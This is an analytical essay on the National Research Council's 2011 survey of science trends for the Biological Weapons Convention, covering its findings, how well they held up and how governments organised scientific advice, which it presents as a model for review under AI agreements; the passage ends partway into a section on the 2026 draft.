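# The 2011 National Research Council review of life-sciences trends for the Biological Weapons Convention, and its use as a model for technical review under AI agreements

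## The treaty and how the 2011 review was set up

The National Research Council's *Life Sciences and Related Fields* (2011) is a survey of scientific advances that bear on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that bans biological and toxin weapons. The Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, produced the survey with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a worldwide network of science academies, and two international scientific unions, in biochemistry and microbiology. They offered it to the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in December 2011. At these conferences, held about every five years, member governments assess how the treaty is working and decide what to do next. Technology keeps changing after governments sign a treaty, so somebody has to tell diplomats whether the text still fits. This difficulty prompted the survey, and an international agreement on AI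 would face it too.

### What the treaty bans

The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It was the first international disarmament agreement to outlaw an entire class of weapons; the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. The text runs to about four pages. When Burundi ratified in October 2011, according to UNODA's *News from 2011* (2011), a bulletin of the UN's disarmament office, the number of States Parties (the countries bound by the treaty) rose to 165. Under its main articles they undertake:

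- never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons (Article I);
- to destroy any they have, or divert them to peaceful purposes (Article II);
- not to transfer such weapons or help anyone else to get them (Article III);
- to pass whatever national measures the ban requires (Article IV);
- to consult one another about problems (Article V);
- to take suspected breaches to the UN Security Council and cooperate with any investigation (Article VI);
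- to assist a country that a violation has put in danger (Article VII);
- to do all this in a way that encourages peaceful biology and the exchange of equipment and knowledge (Article X).

Article I does not mention use, but later Review Conferences affirmed that using a biological weapon amounts to breaking it.

Article I bans states from holding biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that no protective, medical or other peaceful purpose can justify. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, does not rely on a list of germs. For example, a laboratory that uses protein toxins from pathogens against cancer may keep enough for that work, but not an amount that no peaceful work could explain. A second clause covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use.

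A ban by purpose has the advantage of covering things invented after it was drafted. The treaty entered into force just as biologists were learning to recombine DNA, and the first Review Conference agreed that Article I already covered engineered organisms. Later conferences affirmed the same for molecular biology and genome research. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, still describes the definition as resilient and adaptable. The disadvantage is that purpose is much harder for an inspector to judge than whether an item is on a list, and the BWC has no inspectors.

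To fix this, governments negotiated for years over a protocol to verify compliance, but the effort failed in 2001. In 2002 they agreed instead on an intersessional programme of yearly meetings between Review Conferences, which discuss set topics but cannot take binding decisions. The treaty's secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, had a staff of three in 2010. Work on verification then stalled for two decades. Paxton and Yassif (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development*, credit the Ninth Review Conference of 2022 with reopening the subject. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) still listed both verification and the review of new science as matters to address.

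### Three earlier workshops

Article XII required a Review Conference within five years of the treaty's entry into force, and required it to take account of "any new scientific and technological developments" relevant to the treaty. The text called for only one such conference, but governments have continued to hold them. Science played a small part in these conferences. Some States Parties submitted background papers, and the secretariat added others. The National Research Council observes that the final documents typically noted the papers without addressing how new developments might affect the treaty's scope.

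The first attempt to bring in outside scientists was for a different treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the CWC, already had a standing Scientific Advisory Board, but before the treaty's first Review Conference the board and the OPCW's staff wanted to hear from a wider range of chemists. The OPCW asked the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) to organise a workshop. No independent scientific organisation had ever been invited to contribute directly to an arms control treaty's review conference. IUPAC lacked the staff to support the event, so the US National Academy of Sciences acted as secretariat. The academies used the same model for the BWC in 2006, and IUPAC repeated it for the OPCW in 2007.

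| Workshop | Treaty | Organisers | People | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen, July 2002 | CWC | IUPAC, at the OPCW's request | 79 | 34 |
| London, September 2006 | BWC | Royal Society, with the academies' network and the International Council for Science | 84 | 23 |
| Zagreb, April 2007 | CWC | IUPAC, at the OPCW's request | 68 | 30 |
| Beijing, October–November 2010 | BWC | National Research Council and partners | almost 80 | 28 |

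The four workshops were about the same size but differed in how they were connected to their treaties. The chemical workshops were held for the OPCW, which paid a substantial share of the costs of the Zagreb meeting. Planning for Zagreb began in late 2006, and the OPCW had the summary report by July 2007, for a conference in 2008. The BWC has no comparable organisation that could commission or pay for a study. The academies organised the London workshop on their own initiative in September 2006, for a conference that December, where the organisers presented the report at a lunch seminar. According to the National Research Council, all four workshops, including those held for the OPCW, had trouble finding funds and staff in time.

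Roderick Flower, a pharmacologist at Queen Mary University of London, chaired the London meeting and later the Beijing one. In his preface to the 2011 survey, he describes what the organisers learned in London. Asking researchers to describe the "state of the science" in their own fields worked well, provided that a discussion of what it meant for the treaty followed. Technical experts from government and the policy world added a great deal when they engaged directly with the researchers. Small groups needed enough time because they could go into detail that a plenary session could not. Flower also concluded that international scientific bodies could help governments see how much was changing and how widely research had spread around the world. The plan for Beijing follows these lessons closely.

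The academies' network, one of the organising bodies, has had several names but kept the initials IAP. It was the InterAcademy Panel on International Issues in 2006, IAP—the Global Network of Science Academies by 2011, and the InterAcademy Partnership by the time of its *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024).

### The task, the committee and the topics

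Under its written statement of task, an international committee would plan a workshop on trends that might help someone make new or deadlier biological weapons, or help others detect, prevent and treat attacks. The committee would then write a report with findings on which all its members agreed, and staff would write a short factual summary in the meantime. The report could explore what the science implied for the treaty, but it "would not make recommendations".

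The National Research Council explains that the report made no proposals because it was for the States Parties to decide how to respond, and they had to weigh many things besides the state of the science. The earlier workshops had followed the same pattern. Leaving out proposals also has a practical advantage, since a government that dislikes a proposal has a motive to attack the evidence behind it. However, a reader who accepts every finding still does not know what the scientists would have done in response.

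The rule applied only to the document, so the institutions involved could still make recommendations. Pincock's *Call for bioweapons panel* reported that the Royal Society, which hosted the London workshop, had publicly called for an international scientific advisory panel for the BWC. The committee itself did not follow the rule completely. The workshop discussed how scientists might advise the treaty more regularly, although this was outside the formal mandate, and the survey's last conclusion suggests where the Review Conference should start on that question.

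Agreement among ten scientists from different countries carries more weight than one expert's opinion, but requiring consensus also obscures disputes. The National Research Council concedes that a broad consensus "may mask considerable complexity", and that scientists at both BWC workshops sometimes disagreed about how far a line of research had advanced or how feasible a task was. Those disagreements can matter more to a treaty review than the points on which everyone agrees.

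The committee had ten members from eight countries. Two members, including Flower, came from the United Kingdom, two from the United States, and one each from Brazil, China, France, Poland, South Africa and Uganda. Nine were scientists or research administrators, in fields from infectious disease to nanotechnology. The tenth, Ralf Trapp, was a consultant on chemical and biological arms control. No member came from Russia, India or the Middle East. Several had ties to the convening bodies. Li Huang directed an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Andrzej Górski chaired the IAP's working group on biosecurity, and Iqbal Parker spoke for the biochemists' union at the opening reception.

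The committee chose topics and speakers by drawing on its members' knowledge and consulting other scientists, as well as officials in governments and international organisations who dealt with the BWC or related arms control. It mixed new subjects with updates on ones from the earlier workshops, and described the result as a selection and a snapshot. *Trends in Science and Technology Relevant to the Biological and Toxin Weapons* (Bowman, Hughes and colleagues, 2011) reproduces the agenda, which roughly follows the order in which a weapon would be made, used and defended against. The sessions began with design, fabrication and production, moved on to dispersal and delivery, detection, and countermeasures, and ended with how scientists communicate. Committee members gave four of the twenty presentations, so some of the evidence the committee later weighed came from its own members.

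### From Beijing to the final draft

The workshop ran from 31 October to 3 November 2010 at the Institute of Biophysics of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Almost 80 people attended, including working researchers and technical experts from governments and non-governmental organisations. They came from 28 countries, so at most about one in six States Parties had a national among the participants.

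Each of the two full days had plenary talks and a long small-group session, and rapporteurs reported back to everyone the next morning. The organisers gave the groups set questions. They asked which recent or expected developments mattered most, and whether any could change the concepts, materials or delivery methods of biological weapons. They also asked which technical hurdles someone would have to clear before there was cause for concern, and how the same advances might improve defence. The question about hurdles is the most useful for a treaty, because it replaces a vague worry about a field with specific hurdles that a later review can check. Participants spent the final morning on conclusions and on ways to improve scientific advice to the BWC.

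The organisers kept the talks apart from the discussion of implications because researchers can reliably explain what a technique does and where it fails, but may not have considered its use in weapons. Etienne de Villiers, who works on bioinformatics at a livestock research institute in Kenya, began by telling the meeting that he had never considered that anyone might use his research for offensive weapons. Government experts were there partly to raise such possibilities, and partly to give diplomats a simpler account of the science than scientists tend to give one another.

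Staff then wrote up the plenary talks. The summary by Bowman and colleagues reports only what the speakers presented, and the speakers had the chance to check the passages about themselves. It leaves out the small-group discussions because they were meant for the committee's use. This narrow scope helped get the facts to governments early, at the Preparatory Committee for the Review Conference in April 2011, but the public learned what the small groups discussed only through the committee's own conclusions.

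The full draft went to eight outside reviewers under the National Academies' standard procedure. Reviewers comment in confidence, are not asked to endorse the conclusions, and do not see the final version. Edwin Przybylowicz, a retired Eastman Kodak scientist, oversaw the review and was responsible for making sure that every comment was considered. Four of the reviewers, Gerald Epstein, Robert Mathews, Piers Millett and Kathryn Nixdorff, had attended the workshop, so they were only partly outsiders. Millett and Nixdorff had also spoken at it, and Millett worked for the treaty's secretariat. People with that background catch errors about the BWC that a stranger would miss, but they are less likely to ask whether the workshop had looked at the wrong things, so that task fell mainly to the other four.

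### Who paid, and how independent the review was

The organisers described the survey as an independent contribution from the scientific community. The National Research Council lists all its funders, which included the US State Department, the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction), the US National Institutes of Health and the British government's Global Partnership Programme. The rest of the money came from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the IAP and the US National Academies. Officials from the State Department, the defence agency and the British programme gave welcome remarks at the opening reception and are listed as participants. The British official, Lorna Miller, was later one of three reviewers of the April summary.

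Flower acknowledges in the preface that National Research Council staff also did much of the initial drafting. The Council is part of a private institution, but that institution's charter from Congress requires it to advise the US federal government. A diplomat from a country on bad terms with Washington could reasonably have questioned whether the review was independent of the US government.

But eight of the ten committee members worked outside the United States, and the committee, not the funders, could choose the topics. A Chinese state institution hosted the meeting, helped pay for it and had a member on the committee. Seven participants came from China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, so the American defence official was not the only person there with a military employer. The ban on recommendations also left sponsors with little to gain from the report.

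The survey looks independent of any single government, but rather less independent of governments as a group. If the funding had an effect, it more plausibly influenced the choice of questions than the answers. For example, the agenda has no session on national biodefence programmes, although these are among the hardest cases to judge under a treaty whose prohibitions depend on purpose. That may simply reflect the mandate, which covered science and not what states do with it, and nothing in the published record suggests that a funder asked for the omission.

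### Publication and calendar

The survey's exact publication date is uncertain, but the evidence narrows it to about eight weeks. Its reference list, on the National Academies Press website, includes a web page accessed on 14 September 2011, so the text was still in progress then. A blog post of 8 November, *Trends in Science and Technology Relevant to the Biological Weapons Convention* (2011), carries the publisher's description, which suggests that the survey was out by that date. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's entry for the survey gives November, and a rights catalogue dates the paperback to December. An online version released before the printed book would explain the difference.

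The factual summary took five months from the Beijing workshop, and the full survey took ten to twelve. The Review Conference opened on 5 December 2011, thirteen months after the workshop, and ran until 22 December. The whole project probably lasted about two years, since the Sloan Foundation's award number and the National Academies' project code both appear to date from 2009.

Governments thus had the committee's findings for less than twelve weeks before the conference, and perhaps for only four. Preparations were well advanced by then. According to UNODA, the conference's president-designate, the Dutch ambassador Paul van den IJssel, had written to the States Parties on 6 June about background documents and developing substantive proposals. At that point governments had the April summary, which covered the science but deliberately left out the committee's conclusions.

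## What the review found and how well it held up

The committee worked from twenty presentations, on subjects from vaccine design to social media. For most fields, it described recent developments, using the presentations and published research, and then asked how these developments could help or harm the treaty. It sorted the results under three trends, drew nine findings and ended with four conclusions. The trends were a way to organise the evidence, not a discovery, and the National Research Council acknowledged that people already cited them frequently.

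### Pace, diffusion and convergence

The clearest evidence that research was speeding up came from DNA sequencing. By 2011 a laboratory could read a whole human genome for less than $10,000, and since 2008 the cost had fallen faster than predicted by Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. But scientists' understanding of biological systems lagged well behind the data. According to the National Research Council, Andrew Pitt of the University of Glasgow told the workshop that a model of a single signalling pathway in a cell had to account for 322 components and 211 reactions. The committee expected this complexity to remain a serious barrier for the foreseeable future.

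Research capacity was also spreading to more countries, a trend the committee called diffusion. In 2008 more than a third of scientific articles had authors from more than one country. The National Research Council cites figures showing that the combined share of published articles from the United States and the European Union fell from 69% in 1995 to 59% in 2008, while Asia's share rose from 14% to 23%. Access was still very uneven. In low-income countries, only about 6% of people could use the web in 2007.

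The third trend was convergence, as biologists worked more closely with chemists, engineers and computer scientists. The National Research Council observed that chemists were getting better at making biological molecules, and biologists at engineering cells to produce chemicals. This matters for arms control mainly where the BWC and the CWC overlap. Both treaties cover toxins, because a toxin is a poisonous chemical that a living thing produces. For example, states must declare their ricin under the CWC, which, unlike the BWC, has a verification system.

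All three trends continued after 2011, but this is weak evidence of the committee's foresight. The committee gave no rate or threshold for any of them, so later events could hardly have proved it wrong.

### The nine findings

The committee identified no discovery since 2006 that had "fundamentally altered the nature of life sciences research", although understanding had grown in many areas (Finding I). Progress had been fastest in the tools biologists use, such as computing, communications and automated laboratory equipment (Finding II). The committee said governments needed to understand how convergence affected existing treaties before deciding whether to adapt them (Finding III). New production methods had cut the time needed to make proteins and might allow smaller facilities, which would be harder to detect (Finding IV).

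Findings V to VIII dealt with defence:

- Microbial forensics, the use of laboratory analysis to trace where a germ came from, could help to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.
- Biosensors for individual use had improved, although designers still had to trade off qualities such as sensitivity and specificity.
- Sensors, disease monitoring, vaccine research and forensics worked best in combination.
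- More States Parties could now contribute to carrying out the treaty, for example by expanding disease surveillance.

Finding IX was about technical obstacles that, once removed, would let a field advance quickly. Nearly half of the findings were about detecting and responding to disease, and only Findings II and IV referred directly to preventing misuse. The mandate covered both benefits and risks, but ten people from eight countries may have found it easier to agree on the benefits. The National Research Council conceded that many of the findings would not surprise anyone who followed the research.

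Finding I is the hardest to interpret, because the committee never defined a fundamental change. Its only examples of a breakthrough on that scale, given elsewhere in the survey, are penicillin and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that transformed genetics. By that standard, even the first synthetic genome to run a living bacterial cell, reported in 2010, did not qualify. A delegate could easily have taken the finding as reassurance. In a submission to the same Review Conference, included in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *New scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention*, China described biology as "developing very fast" and the hostile use of new biotechnology as a growing threat. The two accounts are compatible, since a field can move quickly without changing fundamentally, but they would give a reader different impressions.

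### The four conclusions

The committee found that none of the trends fell outside Article I (Conclusion 1), but added that surprises were possible, including in fields it had not assessed in depth. The London workshop had reached the same conclusion in 2006. Article I defines its ban by purpose, which makes any other conclusion unlikely. Diplomats could still use the finding to reaffirm the treaty's scope, but they could learn little from it about how dangerous the new science was.

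The committee did have to interpret the treaty on one point, because Article I bans means of delivery "designed" for hostile use, and companies design inhalers and drug carriers to treat patients. The National Research Council records that the committee read the article as covering advanced delivery systems if someone used them to deliver biological agents in violation of the treaty. The committee left open whether anyone could scale up a device made for one patient so that it reached many people.

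Conclusion 2 was that the developments would affect every major article of the treaty, creating both problems and opportunities. An article-by-article table in the survey supports it. In condensed form, the entries after Article I are:

| Article | Main effects the committee identified |
|---|---|
| II (destroying weapons) | Sensors could help monitor destruction, and vaccines could make it safer |
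| III (no transfers) | Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA; norms among scientists discourage misuse |
| IV (national measures) | States may need new laws; wider access could make weapons easier for terrorists to develop |
| V (consultation) | Surveillance and joint research make concerns easier to discuss |
| VI (investigations) | Forensics may help identify the source of an outbreak |
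| VII (assistance) | States can share vaccines, treatments and forensic skills |
| IX (chemical weapons) | Overlap between chemistry and biology makes dialogue with the CWC valuable |
| X (peaceful cooperation) | Online tools and joint projects spread the benefits of research |

This table may be the most reusable part of the survey because it goes beyond the question of scope, where the answer hardly changes, and covers the duties that governments have to carry out. However, its entries are mostly good news, and only the one for Article IV describes a new danger.

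In Conclusion 3, the committee said it expected the three trends to continue, called attempts to predict specific developments "problematic", and proposed studying what speeds research up and what holds it back. Conclusion 4 covered how scientists could provide advice for the treaty in future.

### Drivers and roadblocks in place of forecasts

The committee looked for the forces pushing a field forward, which it called drivers, and the unsolved problems holding it back, which it called roadblocks. It did not try to forecast the state of biology.

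Commercial demand was the strongest driver of progress, and the National Research Council expected fields with large markets, such as medical diagnostics, drug delivery and protein production, to advance especially fast. Fields without such markets depend on governments and charities. By one estimate, the US government had spent $19 billion on biodefence research. Spending did not reliably predict progress, since large investments in synthetic biology had so far yielded few commercial products. A market may also push a technology in a direction that is of little use for security. For example, a hospital can accept a sensor that suggests several possible germs, because doctors can also examine the patient, but a false alarm from a sensor that monitors for attacks could set off an emergency response.

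The committee listed six roadblocks for later reviewers to watch:

- mathematical and computer models that predict how biological systems behave;
- enough understanding of the immune system to adjust it in a controlled way;
- the design of more complex synthetic biological pathways;
- delivery of drugs or genes to chosen cells, with little loss on the way;
- a more detailed understanding of the nervous system, and ways to deliver molecules to it;
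- small, affordable biosensors that work in real time outside the laboratory.

This method has an advantage over forecasting because nobody has to guess when a problem will be solved, and a later review can check whether it has been. But the committee gave no measure of success for any of the six problems and assigned nobody to monitor them. A list of known obstacles also misses progress that experts don't expect. The committee recognized this limit and cited RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, whose discovery grew out of attempts to give petunias a deeper purple colour.

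### An example: laboratory kits and services

The committee found that suppliers were selling kits with ready-made ingredients and step-by-step instructions for many basic laboratory techniques, and that other companies would read or make DNA to order. These kits and services let students and hobbyists attempt work that had once required long training. The review cites iGEM, a competition that drew 130 student teams in 2010 to build biological systems from standard DNA parts. It also notes that suppliers were concentrated in Europe, North America and parts of Asia, and that researchers elsewhere faced high costs, shipping delays and regulations.

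This evidence led to part of Finding II, that kits and services had put "some hitherto advanced technologies" within reach of less highly trained people. Article III bars states from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, a duty that is harder to meet when the relevant tools are ordinary products. Article X requires states to allow the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and kits make that exchange easier. States Parties have argued about how to balance these duties since the treaty entered into force. The dispute intensified in the early 1990s, when the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls, extended its controls to biological equipment and germs.

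The committee expected governments to respond under Article IV, which covers national measures. It asked how governments could reach people who work outside institutions and may not know or care about the rules. The FBI was already meeting amateur biologists, iGEM required teams to answer safety questions, and the largest DNA synthesis companies had agreed to screen orders.

The review's warning about the spread of knowledge is strongest in the chapter on diffusion. There, the committee called the spread "a profound challenge" to policies that rely on controlling access, and saw little hope of reversing it. The summary describes the Article III commitments as "more challenging" to meet. None of the nine findings mentions Article III, and the table's entry on it lists only helpful measures. A delegate who read only the findings and the table would have missed the committee's most serious judgement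 on the subject.

How much kits matter for weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing and cannot easily write down. The National Research Council cites a study of a well-known virus synthesis, which concluded that others could not repeat it without the original team's tacit knowledge. It also cites historians of the Soviet weapons programme, who found that results varied between facilities with different organisation and research cultures. But the Council also cites evidence that video journals and online communities were starting to pass on skills that scientists had once learned only in person, and a study of biotechnology companies that found star scientists mattered less as knowledge spread.

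The committee wrote that it "does not have an answer" about what these changes meant for misuse. It did suggest monitoring whether biologists were adopting tools that had already proved good at passing on tacit knowledge in business or online education. Declining to answer was honest, but it left open the question that determines much of the risk from kits.

### How the findings compare with later science

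The academies published a successor review on 16 December 2015, before the next Review Conference, according to the Royal Society's *Developments in science and technology that impact the Biological and Toxin Weapons* (2015). It grew out of a meeting of 72 delegates from 30 countries in Warsaw that September. The Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* reports that neither the literature reviews nor the discussions found anything outside the treaty, so Conclusion 1 still held. But the meeting also concluded that technological barriers to acquiring and using a biological weapon had been "significantly eroded" since the Seventh Review Conference, although exploiting the most advanced techniques would probably still take the resources of a state. The Royal Society presents the text as a record of discussion, not a consensus, so it carries less formal weight than the 2011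 findings. Many of the same institutions took part in both reviews, so the second is also an imperfect check on the first.

The most important discovery of those years came just months after the 2011 conference. In June 2012 a team led by Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna showed that researchers could program a bacterial enzyme, part of a system called CRISPR, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Early in 2013 other groups used CRISPR to edit genes in human cells. The method was cheaper and easier than earlier ones, and it changed everyday laboratory work much as the polymerase chain reaction had.

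The committee missed gene editing, which was already an active field in 2011. The methods then available were slower and more expensive than CRISPR, but the journal *Nature Methods* chose gene editing as its Method of the Year for 2011. The survey's chapter on the pace of research does not discuss it, and none of the six roadblocks concerns the precise editing of genes. This omission is a more serious fault than failing to predict CRISPR, which no one could fairly have expected the committee to foresee. CRISPR also does not refute Finding I, which looked back to 2006 and made no claim about the future.

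The dispute over H5N1 bird flu is a harder test because the experiments were finished before the survey came out. In September 2011, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had done related work. On 20 December, two days before the Review Conference ended, a US advisory board asked both groups to leave key details out of their papers. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, and journals published both papers later that year, after the board reconsidered.

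The committee could hardly have assessed these results. Staff were still checking web pages for the footnotes on 20 October 2011, but the outside reviewers had probably finished by then. The committee had seen the general problem, though. The National Research Council notes that making a germ more virulent is a useful way to study disease, and that some States Parties might question whether such a project violated Article I. This warning appears in a passage on immunology, and the committee did not make it a finding. H5N1 appears only in a list of diseases that pass from animals to people. The long debate over publishing risky results is in a footnote, as an example of how scientists disagree. This seems to be the survey's clearest failure of emphasis, because the committee identified the issue but did not bring it to governments' attention.

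### Two roadblocks since 2011

Predictive models of biology have advanced a great deal, but unevenly. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments do. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. The 2011 committee had thought that designing organisms from scratch would not be possible for a number of years. The new viruses are far simpler than a cell and resemble a known virus, so they only partly count as organisms designed from scratch.

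Whole cells have proved harder to model. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders reported in 2025 that they had tested seven deep-learning models on predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers alter its genes. None did better than deliberately simple methods. Their comparison predates the AI models of 2026, so it may understate what is now possible. On the evidence of 2025, researchers had largely overcome this roadblock for the structure of single proteins but not for the behaviour of cells. The committee had put all of this under one heading, so a later reviewer could not give a single answer on whether the problem had been solved.

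Targeted delivery has followed the expected course more closely. The Warsaw meeting recorded better targeting and particles that could reach previously inaccessible parts of the body. From late 2020, people received billions of doses of mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which used tiny fatty particles to carry genetic instructions into cells. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a rare metabolic disease by using similar particles to carry a custom-made gene editor to his liver. The liver is a relatively easy target because it naturally takes up such particles from the blood, but reaching other organs, especially the brain, is still difficult. Finding IX had named drug delivery as its example of a roadblock that would give way to rapid development, which was a good choice and required no guess about dates.

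### What should count as success

It would be unfair to fault the survey for every discovery it did not foresee, because the committee declined to predict, warned of surprises and asked for continued monitoring. But such a review cannot be wrong about the future, so readers need to judge it by standards it could have failed.

A survey like this should tell governments what specialists already know. This one did so for sequencing, protein production, drug delivery and sensors, but not for gene editing, and it gave too little prominence to experiments that make germs more dangerous. A survey should also let a later group measure change. This one was right to identify roadblocks, because a later group can check whether they remain, but it didn't say what would count as solving them. Four years later, participants at the Warsaw meeting were still asking for a systematic way to assess new developments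 and for criteria to identify the significant ones. If the committee had named a specific task for the first roadblock, such as predicting how a cell responds when researchers switch off one gene, the scientists in Warsaw could have reported how close anyone had come to doing it.

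## What governments did with the review

On 22 December 2011 the Seventh Review Conference adopted a Final Document that put science and technology on the agenda of every yearly meeting through 2015. Governments created no body to study the subject, added no staff to the secretariat and gave the yearly meetings no power to take decisions. Fifteen years later they were still negotiating over a permanent arrangement.

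### The decisions of December 2011

In earlier programmes the main topics had changed from year to year, but the conference chose three standing items for 2012 to 2015: cooperation and assistance, developments in science and technology, and national implementation. UN Geneva's *Seventh Review Conference of Biological Weapons Convention Adopts Final Document*, a press summary of the closing day, lists four topics under the science item: new developments with potential for hostile use, the management of biological risks, codes of conduct for scientists, and education. Three of the four concern how governments and scientists should behave rather than the science itself. The Final Document also assigned a scientific subject to each year, from tools for reading and making DNA in 2012 to production and delivery methods in 2015.

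Governments kept the yearly total at ten meeting days, five for a Meeting of Experts in summer and five for a Meeting of States Parties in December. Those days had to cover the three standing items and a fourth, which was at first the declarations that states exchange to reassure one another about their biological activities and, from 2014, help for countries under attack. Under the decision, reproduced in the BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report the Meeting of Experts* (2012), the experts were to produce "a factual report". Any conclusion needed consensus, and only the Eighth Review Conference could decide on further action.

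Some governments initially proposed open-ended working groups and more meeting time than the conference finally allowed, according to *The Seventh BWC Review Conference* (BioWeapons Prevention Project, 2011), one of a series of reports by an observer at the talks.

Governments agreed to discuss science every year but kept the secretariat at three posts, adding no one to follow the science for them. States could pay for extra staff voluntarily if they did so openly. On the last afternoon, Portugal's delegate objected that the estimate for the basic budget had risen from $700,000 to $1.4 million. Richard Lennane, who headed the secretariat, blamed exchange rates, and delegates adopted the budget after adding a sentence that it represented "zero real growth".

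### How much came from the survey

The dates suggest that the main decision did not originate with the survey. Australia, Japan and New Zealand's *Proposal for the annual review of advances in science and technology* (2011) is dated 19 October, when the National Academies' staff were still checking the survey's footnotes. The three governments could have read the April summary, but not the committee's conclusion on scientific advice.

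Delegates also had a report by the secretariat and working papers by India and other states, which Gandhi (2012) points to in an article on how the conference dealt with science. From these and China's submission, a delegate who had not read the survey could have learned that biology was advancing quickly and that the treaty needed to keep up.

Neither the UN's press summary nor the BioWeapons Prevention Project's outline of the Final Document mentions the survey. This is only weak evidence that the survey had no influence, because diplomatic texts rarely credit their sources. Piers Millett, the secretariat official who had reviewed a draft of the survey, was deputy secretary of the first Meeting of Experts in July 2012, for which the secretariat wrote four background papers. The survey may well have affected how officials like him explained the science to diplomats.

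Similar arguments appeared at that meeting. According to the BWC Meeting of Experts, the OPCW recommended more contact between the scientists working on the two treaties because their fields were converging, and Britain made much the same point. This matches the committee's third finding, but the OPCW had its own scientists to advise it on this. The review most likely strengthened a case that several governments were already making.

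### The yearly meetings

Eighty-three States Parties, about half the total, attended the July 2012 meeting in Geneva, which spent two sessions on the science item. During the week, States Parties gave 45 presentations or statements on the agenda items, international organisations gave two and invited guests gave three, so few came from outside experts. The chairman, Boujemâa Delmi of Algeria, compiled the ideas in a long table that put each delegation's words beside its name. The meeting recorded that his paper "had not been agreed and had no status".

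John Hart and Ralf Trapp, both specialists in chemical and biological arms control, criticised the meetings for compiling advances without assessing their effect on the treaty. Trapp had sat on the 2011 committee, so he knew what an assessment required. The record of the 2012 meeting supports their criticism. A diplomat can learn from a table of statements what each government thinks, but not whether cheaper DNA synthesis has made one of the treaty's articles harder to enforce.

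The committee's table of articles was a start on such an assessment, but the National Research Council had left policy options to the States Parties. They had to complete the assessment in meetings that had no procedure for it and where a single delegation could block any conclusion. A state has good reason to prefer a list if it expects an assessment to draw attention to its own laboratories.

The academies tried again with the review that grew out of their 2015 meeting in Warsaw. The Eighth Review Conference in 2016 could not agree on a programme of work and left the task to the 2017 Meeting of States Parties. That meeting adopted a programme for 2018 to 2020 that included a separate two-day expert meeting on science (BWC Meeting of Experts, 2019). This was a real improvement on the two sessions of 2012, but the arrangement still depended on who attended and on governments renewing it.

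### Rival ways to organise advice

The 2011 committee warned that politics could intrude on scientific advice, that funding came late and that there were too few staff. The possible arrangements for providing this advice differ mainly in which of these problems they solve.

A standing board is the most familiar option because the chemical weapons treaty has one. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has 25 members, who serve as individuals and advise the organisation's Director-General. Such a board can answer questions as they come up and track a subject for years. The committee's list of roadblocks needed that kind of tracking and never got it. But a board needs money and staff every year, and the BWC has no Director-General to ask it questions or act as an intermediary between the scientists and the governments. A BWC board would report directly to the governments, which would give them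 more reason to fight over who sits on it.

Ad hoc groups cost less. Someone picks the right specialists for one question, and the group dissolves once it has answered. In early 2012, for example, a small group of virologists and treaty experts could have examined what the bird flu experiments meant for Article I. But it is hard to settle who may convene such a group. If every government has to agree, the state whose laboratories are in question can refuse. And once the group dissolves, nobody is responsible for checking whether its answer still holds.

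In a partnership with academies, as in 2011, governments don't choose the scientists, and working researchers who would never join a delegation can take part. This arrangement gives the best protection against political interference. Its funding and staffing are the least secure, because the organisers have to find both again for each review. Governments also don't have to respond to the result.

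A broad survey suits diplomats who need an overview, and it can pick up links between fields, but it can miss an important field, as the 2011 survey missed gene editing. A focused review can reach a judgement about one technology, but only if someone already knows which technology to review. It makes sense to do both, using a broad survey every few years to choose subjects for focused reviews.

Several proposals have tried to combine these advantages. An article published in 2019 compared four models and recommended a hybrid. In February 2024 the academies' network held a trial in Trieste, where 38 experts from 32 countries acted as an advisory body, with AI's effect on biology as the test topic. The Beijing workshop had about twice as many participants but from fewer countries, so a small panel can evidently represent more countries than a large conference. Because academies ran the trial,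 it could not show how governments would behave when they nominated the members or received a report they disliked.

The International Science Council (2025), a global body of scientific unions and academies, proposed a dedicated advisory body to continuously assess new science for the treaty. Its work would include monitoring, horizon-scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) and foresight. The Council wanted these functions clearly defined so that the body could be held to account. Governments had by then accepted in principle that they needed a mechanism, so the main argument was about the details.

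### The draft of 2026

Governments accepted this at the Ninth Review Conference in 2022. The conference set up a Working Group to cover seven subjects, from verification to finance, in 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. It also proposed two new mechanisms, one to review science and one to promote international cooperation under Article X, and asked the group to recommend how to establish them. The group is to report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

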